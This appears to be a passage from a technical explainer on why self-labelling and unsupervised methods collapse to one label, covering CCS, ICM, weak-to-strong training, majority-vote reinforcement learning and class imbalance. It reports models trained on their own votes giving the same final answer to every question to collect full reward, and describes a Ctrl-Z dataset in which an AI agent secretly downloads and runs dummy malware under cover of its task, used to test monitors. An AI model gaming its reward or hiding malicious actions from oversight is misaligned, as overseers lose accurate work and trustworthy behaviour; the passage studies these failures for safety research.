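Batch size matters most for the two remedies that count classes. With one input per batch, the average prediction is the prediction itself, so a balance term directly penalizes confidence. CAMA therefore reduces the weight of its alignment term when batches are small. The reweighting of Nielen and colleagues is identical to ordinary Tent at batch size 1 unless it also uses earlier batches. Even when it used many earlier batches, it reached 56.2% on one model when the images arrived class by class, compared with 62.4% for DeYO.

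### Why the same penalty is safe in CCS

The probe in CCS also has a shared bias, but contrast pairs and centring limit the bias's effect. Raising the bias raises the probabilities of both statements in a pair, so they no longer add up to 1 and the consistency loss grows. Centring, as shown earlier, keeps a linear probe from answering "Yes" to every question.

Test-time adaptation has neither restriction. Images are not paired with opposites, so raising one prediction doesn't force another to fall. Kang and Guo note that entropy minimisation does not prevent a whole batch from moving to the same class. Batch normalisation centres the features but then adds a shift $\beta$, which Tent trains.

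Centring the logits themselves would stop the drift in the four-input example. Subtracting their mean of 0.5 leaves 1.5, 0, 0 and −1.5, which give an average push of 0, and the same subtraction would cancel any later rise in the bias. But a batch that contained only one class would then have logits on both sides of the boundary, and some of its images would get the wrong label. CCS avoids this problem because every contrast pair contains one true and one false statement, whatever the questions are.

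## What stops a language model trained on its own labels from using one label for everything?

A language model trained on its own labels can label every claim "True", which makes the labels easy to predict. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a 2025 method, counters this with rules about which labels are consistent with each other, though one of its two rules still allows every label to be "False". An earlier loss, for training strong models on labels from weak ones, uses a threshold that puts half of each batch in each class. Reinforcement learning from majority votes has no such safeguard, and in two studies it led models to give the same answer to different questions.

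### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces ICM, a method for fine-tuning language models on tasks that people can't label reliably. Each example is a claim that needs the label "True" or "False", such as the claim that a solution to a maths problem is correct, or that response A to a request is better than response B. ICM searches for a good set of labels, then either fine-tunes the model on them or puts them in its prompt as examples.

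The search tries to maximise the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D_{-i}\big) - I(D)$$

where $D$ is the labelled dataset, $x_i$ a claim, $y_i$ its label and $D_{-i}$ all the other claims with their labels. The sum is called mutual predictability. To compute one term of it, ICM shows the model the other labelled claims and reads off the probability that the model gives to $y_i$. $I(D)$ counts the pairs of labels that break a rule, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability against the rules.

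Mutual predictability is high when the labels follow a concept that the model already has. If the prompt contains many maths solutions and the label "True" marks the correct ones, a capable model can infer what the labels mean and predict the next one. But the next label is also easy to predict, whatever the claim is, if every label in the prompt is "True". Like a confidence penalty, the score favours labels that the model is sure of, whether they follow a concept or are simply all the same.

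In an invented example, two pairs of responses are each compared in both orders, which makes four claims. The model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when all four labels are correct, and 0.99 when all four are "True". "A beats B" and "B beats A" can't both be true, so the all-"True" labelling breaks this rule once for each pair. $I(D)$ counts each conflict in both directions, so $I(D) = 4$. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$.

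| Labels | Mutual predictability | Mutual predictability × 50 | Conflicts counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | −0.42 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| All "True" | −0.04 | −2.0 | 4 | −6.0 |

The all-"True" labelling scores higher despite the penalty. In this example $\alpha$ would have to be below about 10 to change that, and Wen and colleagues used values between 20 and 50. They also found that maximising the score still left many conflicts, so they made the search repair conflicts directly.

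### How the search works

Trying every set of labels is impossible for thousands of claims, so ICM builds the set step by step. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight. At each step it picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels. It then checks for conflicts. For each conflicting pair, it chooses the highest-scoring labelling that obeys the rule. After resolving the conflicts, it decides whether to keep the change.

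ICM keeps every change that raises the score. If a change lowers the score by $d$, ICM keeps it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and drops slowly. For $d = 1$, this probability is about 90% at the start and about 46% after 1,000 steps. This technique, simulated annealing, lets the search leave a poor set of labels early on.

ICM needs to repair inconsistent labels before it scores a new one, because a correct new label may contradict several wrong ones and would score poorly before the repair. The search also favours unlabelled claims that share a rule with a labelled one, for example by a factor of 100. If "A beats B" has just received a label, "B beats A" is therefore likely to come up soon, before a long run of identical labels can form.

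Starting with a few labels works better than starting with none or labeling every claim. With none, the model has no examples of the task and performs near chance. When Wen and colleagues gave every claim a label at the start, either at random or by asking the model directly, the search often got stuck. With eight starting labels, the search was fairly robust. Even when all eight were wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

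ICM also avoids CCS's ambiguity between true and false, because its labels are ordinary words that the model already understands. Wen and colleagues give the example of two claims, that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Labeling both claims "True" scores higher than labeling both "False", although either choice satisfies the rules if the reversed claims get the opposite labels.

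### Accuracy with and without outside labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks: judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent. The outside labels are the benchmarks' own for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and one human judgement per example for Alpaca.

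| Task | ICM | Outside labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

ICM came within about a point of the benchmark labels and did better than the single human judgements on Alpaca. CCS was 10 to 28 points behind, even though its figures are for the best layer and the better of the two readings, which can't be chosen without labels. However, CCS trains only a linear probe, while ICM can adjust the language model itself, so better labels may not explain the whole gap.

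When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than chance at predicting which of two poems was "better". Nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun, so the intended labels aren't especially predictable.

### What the rules exclude

In an ablation, Wen and colleagues removed the rules and kept mutual predictability. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately and the search rarely gave every claim the same label, but on Alpaca it almost always did.

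The difference may come from how well the model understands each concept. With ICM labels, the model was 91% accurate on TruthfulQA but only 68% accurate on Alpaca, so correct Alpaca labels are probably much harder for it to predict from one another. Identical labels are about equally easy to predict in both tasks, so they have a larger advantage over correct labels on Alpaca.

Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to the method's success, because the best runs without the rules were often as good as those with them. But someone who needs one usable set of labels can't count on getting the best run, and on a task like Alpaca, whether the method works at all depends on the rules.

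The rule for Alpaca applies to pairs of claims that compare the same two responses in opposite orders. A model that labels every claim "True" always prefers the response named first, and one that labels every claim "False" always prefers the other. Read literally, the rule that both claims can't be true excludes only the all-"True" solution. But in their worked example, Wen and colleagues require the two claims to have opposite labels, which also excludes the all-"False" solution. With this requirement, exactly half of the labels are "True" if the dataset contains every comparison in both orders. The rule then acts as a balance term that counts hard labels, and it is correct for any data without ties. If the dataset contains only one order of each comparison, the rule never applies and excludes neither solution.

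GSM8K and TruthfulQA use a different rule, that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. This excludes the all-"True" solution wherever a question has at least two different answers, but it allows the all-"False" solution. For a question with four answers, one of them correct, all-"False" gets three of the four labels right. The rule therefore can't explain why the search didn't end there. The model's knowledge of the subject and the mixed starting labels are more likely reasons.

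Requiring exactly one true answer per question would exclude the all-"False" solution, but that rule would often be wrong. A language model wrote the GSM8K solutions, and its solutions to a hard problem may all be wrong. The existing rule, which allows at most one true answer, isn't always right either. One TruthfulQA question asks for cities with less rainfall than Boston, and both "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles" are correct. The opposite-label rule for Alpaca is safer because it follows from the wording of the claims and requires no assumption about which answers are listed.

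A larger version of ICM relies on the rules even more directly. Wen and colleagues used it to train a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This version splits the claims into parts, fine-tunes a model on all parts but one, and uses that model to relabel the remaining part. Within each group of related claims, it keeps the most confident prediction and changes the other labels to fit, even if this lowers the score, so every pair of opposite comparisons gets one "True" and one "False". In an automated evaluation, the resulting assistant matched one trained with human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

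### Coherence as a short description

A theoretical account of such methods appeared a year later. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that ICM, debate between copies of a model, and repeated training on a model's own outputs all pursue roughly the same goal. They call it coherence, and define it for a full set of answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ as

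$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{the answers before } i\big)$$

Each term in mutual predictability uses all the other answers, while each term in coherence uses only the earlier ones. By the chain rule of probability, coherence is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. Its negative is the number of bits needed to encode them with the most efficient code based on the model, so the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description.

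The main theorem covers training that also has some correct labels. It gives a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases for methods that maximise accuracy on those labels minus a penalty for a long description. The bound is best when the model behind the code is as close as possible to the process that produced the data, which supports using a pretrained language model. Qiu and colleagues caution that the best lower bound doesn't imply the best results in practice, and that they haven't compared coherence with other penalties.

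The account doesn't cover the one-label solution separately, and its restatement of ICM keeps mutual predictability but leaves out the rules. Coherence alone can't exclude this solution, because identical labels have a very short description. A simple predictor could ignore the claims and, after $n$ "True" labels in a row, assign probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$ to another. Multiplying these probabilities for 100 claims gives 1/101, so 100 "True" labels take 6.7 bits. If a model that has learned the task gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the correct labels take 15.2 bits. They take fewer than 6.7 bits only if that probability is above about 0.955.

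A few correct labels change the result. Suppose a model assigns the two labellings these lengths, and 100 labelled examples are half true and half false. With the theorem's penalty at a 95% confidence level, the correct labelling scores 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 and the all-"True" labelling scores 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19. The labelled examples rule out the constant labelling here, as they do in ordinary supervised training.

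ICM has no such examples. For this case, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretrained model already contains the effect of labels in its training data. They also discuss the worry that coherence could favour answers that fit together but are false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that the truth must be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model. That condition is too weak to rule out the one-label solution, because optimisation selects for the most coherent set. In the example above, the correct labels could easily be more coherent than the average set and still less coherent than 100 identical labels.

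Qiu and colleagues found a similar tendency towards uniform answers in experiments with Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it while the model sees the current answers to the others. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues call this setup lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results.

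In another test, a model with 1 billion parameters solved maths problems from GSM8K. Early runs sometimes collapsed to a narrow range of answers. The researchers reduced this by drawing each new answer from an equal mixture of the model prompted with the current answers and the model prompted with the original ones. With this change, accuracy on problems not used in the sampling rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%.

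### A threshold that splits every batch

Collin Burns, who also led the work on CCS, and colleagues at OpenAI had faced a related problem in 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* they fine-tuned a strong language model on labels from a weaker one, as a model of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The strong model can learn the weak model's mistakes along with the task. To counter this, they added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the strong model for standing by its own predictions:

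$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\ f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\ \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, $f(x)$ is the strong model's probability of "true", and $f_w(x)$ is the weak model's label. The target $\hat f_t(x)$ is the strong model's own label, 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ on this target grew during early training to as much as 0.75.

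A fixed threshold of $t = 0.5$ can push a whole batch towards one class. If the strong model's probabilities for four claims are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, all four of its own labels are 1, and training on them raises all four probabilities. Burns and colleagues instead reset $t$ for every batch so that half of the predictions lie above it. In this example, $t$ could be 0.75, which gives the labels 1, 1, 0 and 0.

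The weak labels also discourage collapse, but less strongly when $\alpha$ is large. Suppose half of them are 1 and half are 0. With $t = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.75$, the best constant output above 0.5 is 0.875, which has a loss of 0.377. Without the confidence loss, no constant output has a loss below 0.693. The same limit applies with the balancing threshold, because half of the strong model's own labels are then 1 and half are 0.

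The threshold is thus a balance constraint on hard labels. It is as strict as the opposite-label rule in ICM, but it assumes that half of the claims in a batch are true, which may not be the case.

### Rewards from majority votes

Reinforcement learning usually trains a language model on maths problems by rewarding answers that match a known solution. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the known solution with a pseudo-label, which is the most common final answer among 32 that the model writes for each problem. Answers that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

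The reward is highest when all 32 answers agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that such training drives the probability of the initially most likely answer to a given question to 1. The model becomes certain of that answer, and if it is wrong, the error becomes permanent. A model could still be certain of a different answer to each question, but as Shafayat and colleagues point out, a model that gives every question the same answer also receives the maximum reward. The vote compares only answers to the same question, so the reward contains no balance term.

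When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on its own labels for three sets of problems, it at first improved about as fast as a model trained with correct solutions, and its peak accuracy on separate tests was roughly double that of the original model. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-level problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with incoherent text and the final answer 1. The reward jumped as accuracy fell. A penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight of 0.001, didn't prevent the collapse.

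A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. Accuracy stayed stable for longer on the easier MATH set, but Shafayat and colleagues saw the smaller model collapse there too when they trained it for more than two passes through the data.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the same outcome for Qwen2.5-3B on science problems. At step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer regardless of the problem and received the full reward. In the paper's two examples, the model's working contained the correct result, 68.4 grams for a problem about a sugar solution and a formula for one about a rotating wheel, but the final answer was still 0. The collapse affected the final answer, which the vote counted, but left much of the reasoning intact. Similarly, an encoder's features can stay informative after its clusters have collapsed.

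Other methods reward confidence or low entropy instead of agreement. An image classifier can minimise entropy by assigning every image to one class with full confidence, and a language model rewarded for confident final answers can likewise give the same answer to every question. A reward for low entropy over the whole text would penalise the collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues, which wrote almost random, high-entropy text before an unchanging final answer, but it would not penalise a short fixed reply. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes it as unsettled when training without labels works. It lists collapse among the known failures of such training, along with reinforcement of the model's existing preferences and loss of correct answers when the majority is wrong.

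### Why hard problems collapse sooner

The training method helps explain why the choice of problems matters. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other 31 answers to the same problem. If 24 of the 32 answers agree, each of those 24 has an advantage of 1 − 23/31, or 0.26, and each of the other eight has an advantage of −0.77, so training makes the majority answer more likely. If all 32 agree, every advantage is 0 and the problem has no further effect on training.

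Easy problems soon reach this point. On hard problems the answers stay divided, so the pressure towards agreement continues and an answer may need only a few votes to win. If a generic answer such as 1 wins on several hard problems, training may raise its probability on other problems, where it then wins more votes. This would be the same kind of drift as a shared bias in an image classifier. Shafayat and colleagues suggest more generally that, on difficult data, becoming consistent is easier for a model than learning the task.

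Their results fit this explanation. When they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy didn't collapse in three passes through the data. Selecting problems by how often the original model's answers agreed also worked, and it requires no labels. The average reward quickly rose to about 0.9, so further agreement could add little. They warn that longer training could still cause a collapse.

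The model also kept its accuracy when Shafayat and colleagues trained it directly on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. They say that its predictions for each problem, in nearly every case, degenerated to a single response. Since accuracy stayed high, these responses must still have differed between problems. With so few problems, the votes on each became nearly unanimous before the model could settle on one answer for all of them.

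Another remedy is to keep the labels constant during training. Shafayat and colleagues took the original model's most common answer to each problem and used it as the label throughout. Training was much more stable than with continually updated labels, and performance was comparable. The stored answers differ between problems, so a model that always answers 1 is rewarded only where the stored answer is 1. In this respect they work like ordinary labels, but training can no longer correct them as the model improves.

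Stopping training early also keeps the model at its peak accuracy. Accuracy on different tests peaked at nearly the same training step, and correct solutions for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find that step.

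## What does it cost to assume balanced classes when the real classes are uneven?

A balance term that assumes equal classes can give a wrong labelling a better score than the right one. If one class holds 90% of the inputs, the classifier can improve its score by splitting that class and merging one part with the rare class. Uneven answers cause a different problem in CCS, where centring then removes part of the difference between true and false statements. A weaker or more accurate assumption about class sizes reduces these problems, but it also weakens the protection against assigning every input to one class.

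### Ninety inputs in one class and ten in the other

Suppose 90 of 100 inputs belong to class A and 10 to class B. A correct and fully confident classifier has an average prediction of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.325. A classifier that wrongly assigns 40 of the class A inputs to class B has an average prediction of 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so the even split scores higher whenever splitting class A raises the average entropy of the individual predictions by less than 0.368.

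That allowance is large enough that a classifier could be completely undecided about 52 of the inputs, put 24 confidently in each class, and still have a mutual information of 0.333, slightly more than the correct labelling has. The entropy the cut actually adds depends on the data and the classifier, and large weights can keep it small even when the boundary runs through a dense group.

Overall accuracy can favor a collapsed classifier. The even split gets 60 of the 100 inputs right, while the one-class constant gets 90 right. Averaging the accuracies for the two classes reverses the order, with 78% for the even split and 50% for the constant.

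### Benchmarks with equal classes

Much of the evidence for balance terms comes from datasets whose classes are balanced. Zhou and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that maximising the entropy of cluster sizes works on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because their true classes happen to be equally large. ImageNet-50 is almost perfectly balanced too, so *DeepDPM* (2022) had to create an uneven version by drawing random class proportions. *CLUBench* (2026) reports how uneven the clusters are in each of its datasets.

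Methods that never mention clusters can also make this assumption. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* that several methods for training image encoders without labels correspond, under some simplifying assumptions, to variants of k-means and favour features that divide the data into groups of roughly equal size. They call this built-in assumption a uniform prior.

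To test the effect of assuming balanced classes, researchers trained encoders on ImageNet with two kinds of batches. One kind contained images from 960 of the 1,000 classes. The other contained images from only eight classes for SimCLR and two for VICReg and MSN. Each image had the same overall chance of appearing under both schemes. With few classes per batch, ImageNet accuracy fell by 11.2 points for SimCLR and by 17.7 points each for VICReg and MSN. MAE and data2vec, which don't spread out the features of a batch, lost less than one point.

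A batch with only two classes can't fill many clusters evenly if the clusters follow the classes, so the encoder has to group images by other features. Consistent with this, MSN's clusters resembled ImageNet classes after training on balanced batches, but reflected shape, pose and texture after training on two-class batches. This is an extreme test, though, because ordinary uneven data would rarely produce such batches.

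Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) reported a more favourable result in an earlier paper, *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, which tested their equal-size constraint on uneven versions of CIFAR-10. In the harshest version, they removed 10% of one class, 20% of the next, and so on. Every method got worse, including supervised training, but theirs still beat k-means. They concluded that the constraint acts as a general regulariser and doesn't exploit equal classes. An equal-size constraint can work on uneven data partly because a common class can fill several clusters when there are more clusters than classes. *Beyond Looking Up, Try Looking Around* (2026), a paper on clustering short texts, nevertheless describes the method as unsuitable for imbalanced datasets.

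### How centring removes the truth signal in CCS

CCS centres the "Yes" and "No" statements separately to remove the effect of the ending. But if most of the correct answers are "Yes", most "Yes" statements are true, and their average also contains part of the truth signal. The relevant balance is between questions whose answer is "Yes" and those whose answer is "No", since half of all the statements are true in any case.

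In the earlier invented example, the ending contributes 10 or −10 to the activation and truth contributes 1 or −1. Suppose that the answer to nine of ten questions is "Yes". The "Yes" statements have activations of 11 for those nine questions and 9 for the tenth, with an average of 10.8. After centring, the nine true statements are at 0.2 and the false one is at −1.8. The signs are still right, but a small drop in activation can make a true statement negative. If the model is less confident about one of them and its activation is 10.7, the average becomes 10.77 and the statement ends up at −0.07. Its "No" partner ends up at 0.07, so the probe wrongly answers "No". If five answers were "Yes" and five were "No", the same statement would be at 0.73.

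Undoing this requires more information. In the ten-question example, the averages of the two groups differ by 21.6, of which 20 comes from the ending and 1.6 from truth, but we can't work out that split from the activations alone.

Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed the problem while trying to replicate the original CCS results, which all came from balanced data. They argue that when every answer is "Yes", centring places the true and false groups on top of each other, so accuracy should fall to 50%. In another sketch, only a third of the questions have the answer "Yes", and centring reverses one pair in three, so even a probe that has found the right direction is only 66.7% accurate.

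Angsten and Hays then trained CCS on some of the original models and datasets after discarding some of the examples with one of the two answers. On the IMDB film reviews, performance fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On the sentence pairs of RTE, this happened only at 10/90. They found CCS surprisingly robust on some datasets but consider the losses large enough to rule out relying on it without labels. One likely application they give is asking whether a plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer should nearly always be "No".

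On IMDB, both accuracy and AUROC fell. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and chance is 0.5. Along any fixed direction, centring shifts every question's score difference by the same amount. This moves the point where the answer switches from "Yes" to "No" but keeps the questions in the same order, so it can lower accuracy but not AUROC. Someone who knew the true proportions could move the switching point back. The fall in AUROC suggests that training had also found a worse direction.

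This is plausible because centring leaves less variation along the truth direction when the answers are uneven. If a share $q$ of the answers is "Yes", the variance of the truth signal among the "Yes" statements is $4q(1-q)$ times what it would be with balanced answers. That factor is 0.36 for a 90/10 split and about 0.04 for 99/1. Another difference between the statements that divides the questions evenly keeps its full variance, so training can become more likely to pick out that difference than truth.

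### Training on maths solutions and command sequences

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on uneven data. Unsupervised elicitation means getting accurate answers from a language model without labels for the task. They also studied two other difficulties, misleading features and questions without a definite answer.

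Every method gives each claim a truth score. In prompting methods, the prompt asks whether the claim is true, and the score is the log-probability of the positive answer minus that of the negative one. Some of these methods put labelled examples before the question. In the bootstrapped version, the labels are the model's own predictions, updated over several rounds of prompting. Probes instead take the difference between the two scores in a contrast pair. The probes in the study included CCS, the principal-component method and an easy-to-hard probe, which learns its direction from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

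Canavan and colleagues also tried combining CCS with the easy labels, and combining up to 256 random probes or principal components. Random probes and prompts with random labels served as baselines, while methods with correct labels showed what was achievable. Only these could use information about the true label proportions in training. The unsupervised probes got some help in evaluation, because the researchers chose which output counted as true based on which choice gave the higher AUROC.

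The first imbalance test used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and varied the share of correct solutions to GSM8K maths problems in the training set from 0 to 100%. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and the principal-component method did significantly worse than on balanced data, as expected. When all were incorrect, both methods did as well as on balanced data or better.

Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising, since centring should remove the truth signal in both cases. One possible explanation is that a model represents some wrong solutions as more wrong than others. An obvious blunder and a subtle slip may still differ along the truth direction after centring, and the probe could detect that difference. Correct solutions may vary less along that direction. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it shows that the share of correct answers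 alone doesn't determine how well a probe will work.

The other test, Ctrl-Z, is closer to a practical use. Each example is a sequence of ten bash commands from an AI agent that either carried out its assigned task honestly or used the task as cover for downloading and running a dummy malware file. The data contained 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, and no task appeared in both the training and test sets. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones.

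With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. The makeup of the command sequences can't affect this probe because it trains only on the number comparisons. On Llama 3.1 8B it reached only 0.67, although CCS could reach 0.75 there with balanced training data. Labels from an easy task can thus avoid the imbalance problem, but whether they carry over to the hard task depends on the model.

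Imbalance doesn't explain all of the difficulty. A summary of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that unsupervised methods already did poorly with 50% safe examples. The researchers attribute this to prominent features such as length, which was similar for safe and malicious sequences and so couldn't distinguish them. A method could also score well by recognising a weaker model's style, because that model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones.

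### Supplying the right proportions

If the true proportions are known, the balance term can use them as its target instead of equal shares. The table gives the divergence of the average prediction from each target in the 90/10 example, where lower is better.

| Labelling | Target of 50/50 | Target of 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.368 | 0 |
| Even split | 0 | 0.511 |
| Everything in class A | 0.693 | 0.105 |

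The correct labelling now has the lowest penalty, but the penalty for putting everything in class A has fallen from 0.693 to 0.105. If the balance term has a weight of 1, a correct classifier with an average entropy above 0.105 has a higher loss than one that always predicts class A. With a 99/1 split, this limit is only 0.010. A larger weight raises the limit. With a weight of 10 and a 90/10 split, the best constant classifier predicts close to 0.9 and 0.1 for every input and has a loss of about 0.30, so a correct classifier has a lower loss as long as its average entropy is below about 0.30. Zhang and Boykov's reversed divergence would make the penalty for an empty class infinite here as well.

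Assran and colleagues tested other targets on iNaturalist 2018, a set of about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, some much more common than others. Accuracy in recognising the species was 29.1% with equal shares as the target and 32.1% with the true proportions. A generic power law, in which the share of the $k$-th largest cluster is proportional to $1/k^{0.25}$, gave 30.1% and requires only a rough idea of how uneven the classes are. When they trained on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly equal in size, the same power law lowered accuracy on the species task from 41.9% to 22.0%. A wrong guess about the proportions can therefore lower accuracy by far more than a good guess raises it.

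### Rough labels and a second dataset

Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier, such as simple prompting, to produce rough labels and then resampling the training set to balance it better. This doesn't require knowing the class proportions, but it does require a classifier that can already find the rare class. Suppose 10 of 1,000 command sequences are malicious, and the weak classifier flags 90% of the malicious sequences and 10% of the safe ones, which comes to 9 malicious and 99 safe. If half of the new training set comes from the flagged sequences and half from the rest, only about 4% of it is malicious. With 100 malicious sequences among the 1,000, the same procedure gives about 26%. If the original set contains no malicious sequences, resampling can't add any. Canavan and colleagues also warn that the weak classifier may follow a misleading feature, in which case resampling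 would balance that feature instead.

*Clustering Unclustered Data* (2013) describes a different option for two classes, which uses two unlabelled datasets with different class proportions. Inputs of the same class must have the same distribution in both. If $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the shares of class A in the two datasets, their densities differ by

$$p(x) - p'(x) = (\pi - \pi')\big[p(x \mid A) - p(x \mid B)\big]$$

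The sign of this difference shows which class makes an input more likely, apart from the usual ambiguity about the class names. Because both densities integrate to 1, the sign can't be the same for every input, so the method rules out putting every input in one class without assuming that the classes are equal. Using it doesn't require knowing either proportion, but it does require knowing that only the proportions changed between the datasets. If the second dataset also comes from a different source, the difference may reflect the source.

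### Weakening the balance term

A simpler response is to keep equal shares as the target and lower the weight of the balance term. Let $\lambda$ be its weight, $m_c$ the average entropy of the correct labelling and $m_s$ that of the even split. For the 90/10 example, the losses are

$$L_{\text{correct}} = m_c - 0.325\lambda, \qquad L_{\text{even}} = m_s - 0.693\lambda, \qquad L_{\text{one class}} = 0$$

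The correct labelling has the lowest loss of the three only if

$$\frac{m_c}{0.325} < \lambda < \frac{m_s - m_c}{0.368}$$

The even split scores best if the weight is above the upper limit, and the one-class constant scores best if it is below the lower limit. If $m_c$ is 0.05 and $m_s$ is 0.20, any weight between 0.15 and 0.41 works. If $m_c$ is 0.10 instead, no weight works, because the lower limit (0.31) is above the upper limit (0.27). A suitable weight exists only if the even split is more than 2.1 times as uncertain as the correct labelling. At 99/1 it has to be more than 12 times as uncertain. Choosing a weight doesn't require the exact class proportions, but the range that works depends on them and on two entropies that nobody can identify without labels.

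Zhang, Ren and He (2024), in *P²OT*, compared how strictly methods enforce equal cluster sizes on uneven image datasets. Their versions of the method assign pseudo-labels by either requiring clusters to be exactly equal in size or applying a soft penalty when they are not. Some versions also start with the most confident inputs and gradually add the others. Another method, SLA, only limits how large each cluster can be. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over classes. In the uneven version of CIFAR-100, the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest.

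| Rule for cluster sizes | Confident inputs first | CIFAR-100, uneven | ImageNet-R | iNaturalist, 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal | No | 28.2 | 18.2 | 24.1 |
| Soft penalty | No | 35.9 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| Exactly equal | Yes | 33.4 | 22.2 | 28.5 |
| Soft penalty | Yes | 38.2 | 25.9 | 32.2 |
| Upper limit (SLA) | Yes | 3.3 | 1.0 | 6.3 |

The soft penalty did better than exact equality on all three datasets, with or without the gradual start. On CIFAR-100 without the gradual start, it raised accuracy on the most common 30% of classes from 35.0% to 43.4%, but accuracy on the rarest 30% rose only from 18.7% to 19.6%. This fits the 90/10 calculation, in which requiring equal sizes splits the large class. SLA was too permissive, and Zhang and colleagues report that it assigned the images to a single cluster early in training.

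## What can be checked without labels, and what cannot?

Researchers can check for collapse without labels because it shows in a classifier's outputs. They can count the inputs assigned to each class, measure the confidence of the predictions, and compare the loss with the loss from a constant output. These checks can't show whether the classifier has found the intended classes. In one experiment, CCS probes sorted film reviews by whether the prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed", and a probe that does this can have the lowest possible loss.

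### Five checks for collapse

The table shows the results of four of the checks on five invented classifiers with two classes and 100 inputs. The loss is negative mutual information, so lower is better and every constant output scores 0.

| Probability of class A | Inputs in class A | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy per input | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 for 50 inputs, 0.499 for 50 | 50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.000 |
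| 0.51 for all | 100 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.000 |
| 0.99 for all | 100 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.000 |
| 0.99 for 97 inputs, 0.01 for 3 | 97 | 0.166 | 0.056 | −0.110 |
| 0.99 for 60 inputs, 0.01 for 40 | 60 | 0.674 | 0.056 | −0.618 |

The top row is the undecided constant, 0.5, with a little numerical noise. The noise puts half of the predictions on each side of 0.5, so the count and the average prediction look balanced. The problem is visible only in the average entropy, which is at its maximum, and in the loss. If the output is 0.51 for every input, the average prediction still looks balanced, but the count is 100 to 0.

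The classifier that outputs 0.99 for everything is close to the one-class constant. Its average entropy is as low as that of the useful classifier in the bottom row, but the count and the entropy of the average prediction show that it has collapsed.

The 97-to-3 split fits the definition of collapse because nearly all inputs get the same output, but a correct detector of rare malicious commands would produce the same split. Reading the three exceptions may help distinguish the two cases, as may a rough estimate of how common malicious commands are.

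The comparison with the best constant also works for other losses, such as the CCS loss, where the best constant scores 0.2. The comparison should use new inputs, because a flexible classifier can fit its training set by accident. The comparison is useless if a constant output minimises the objective, as it does in pure entropy minimisation.

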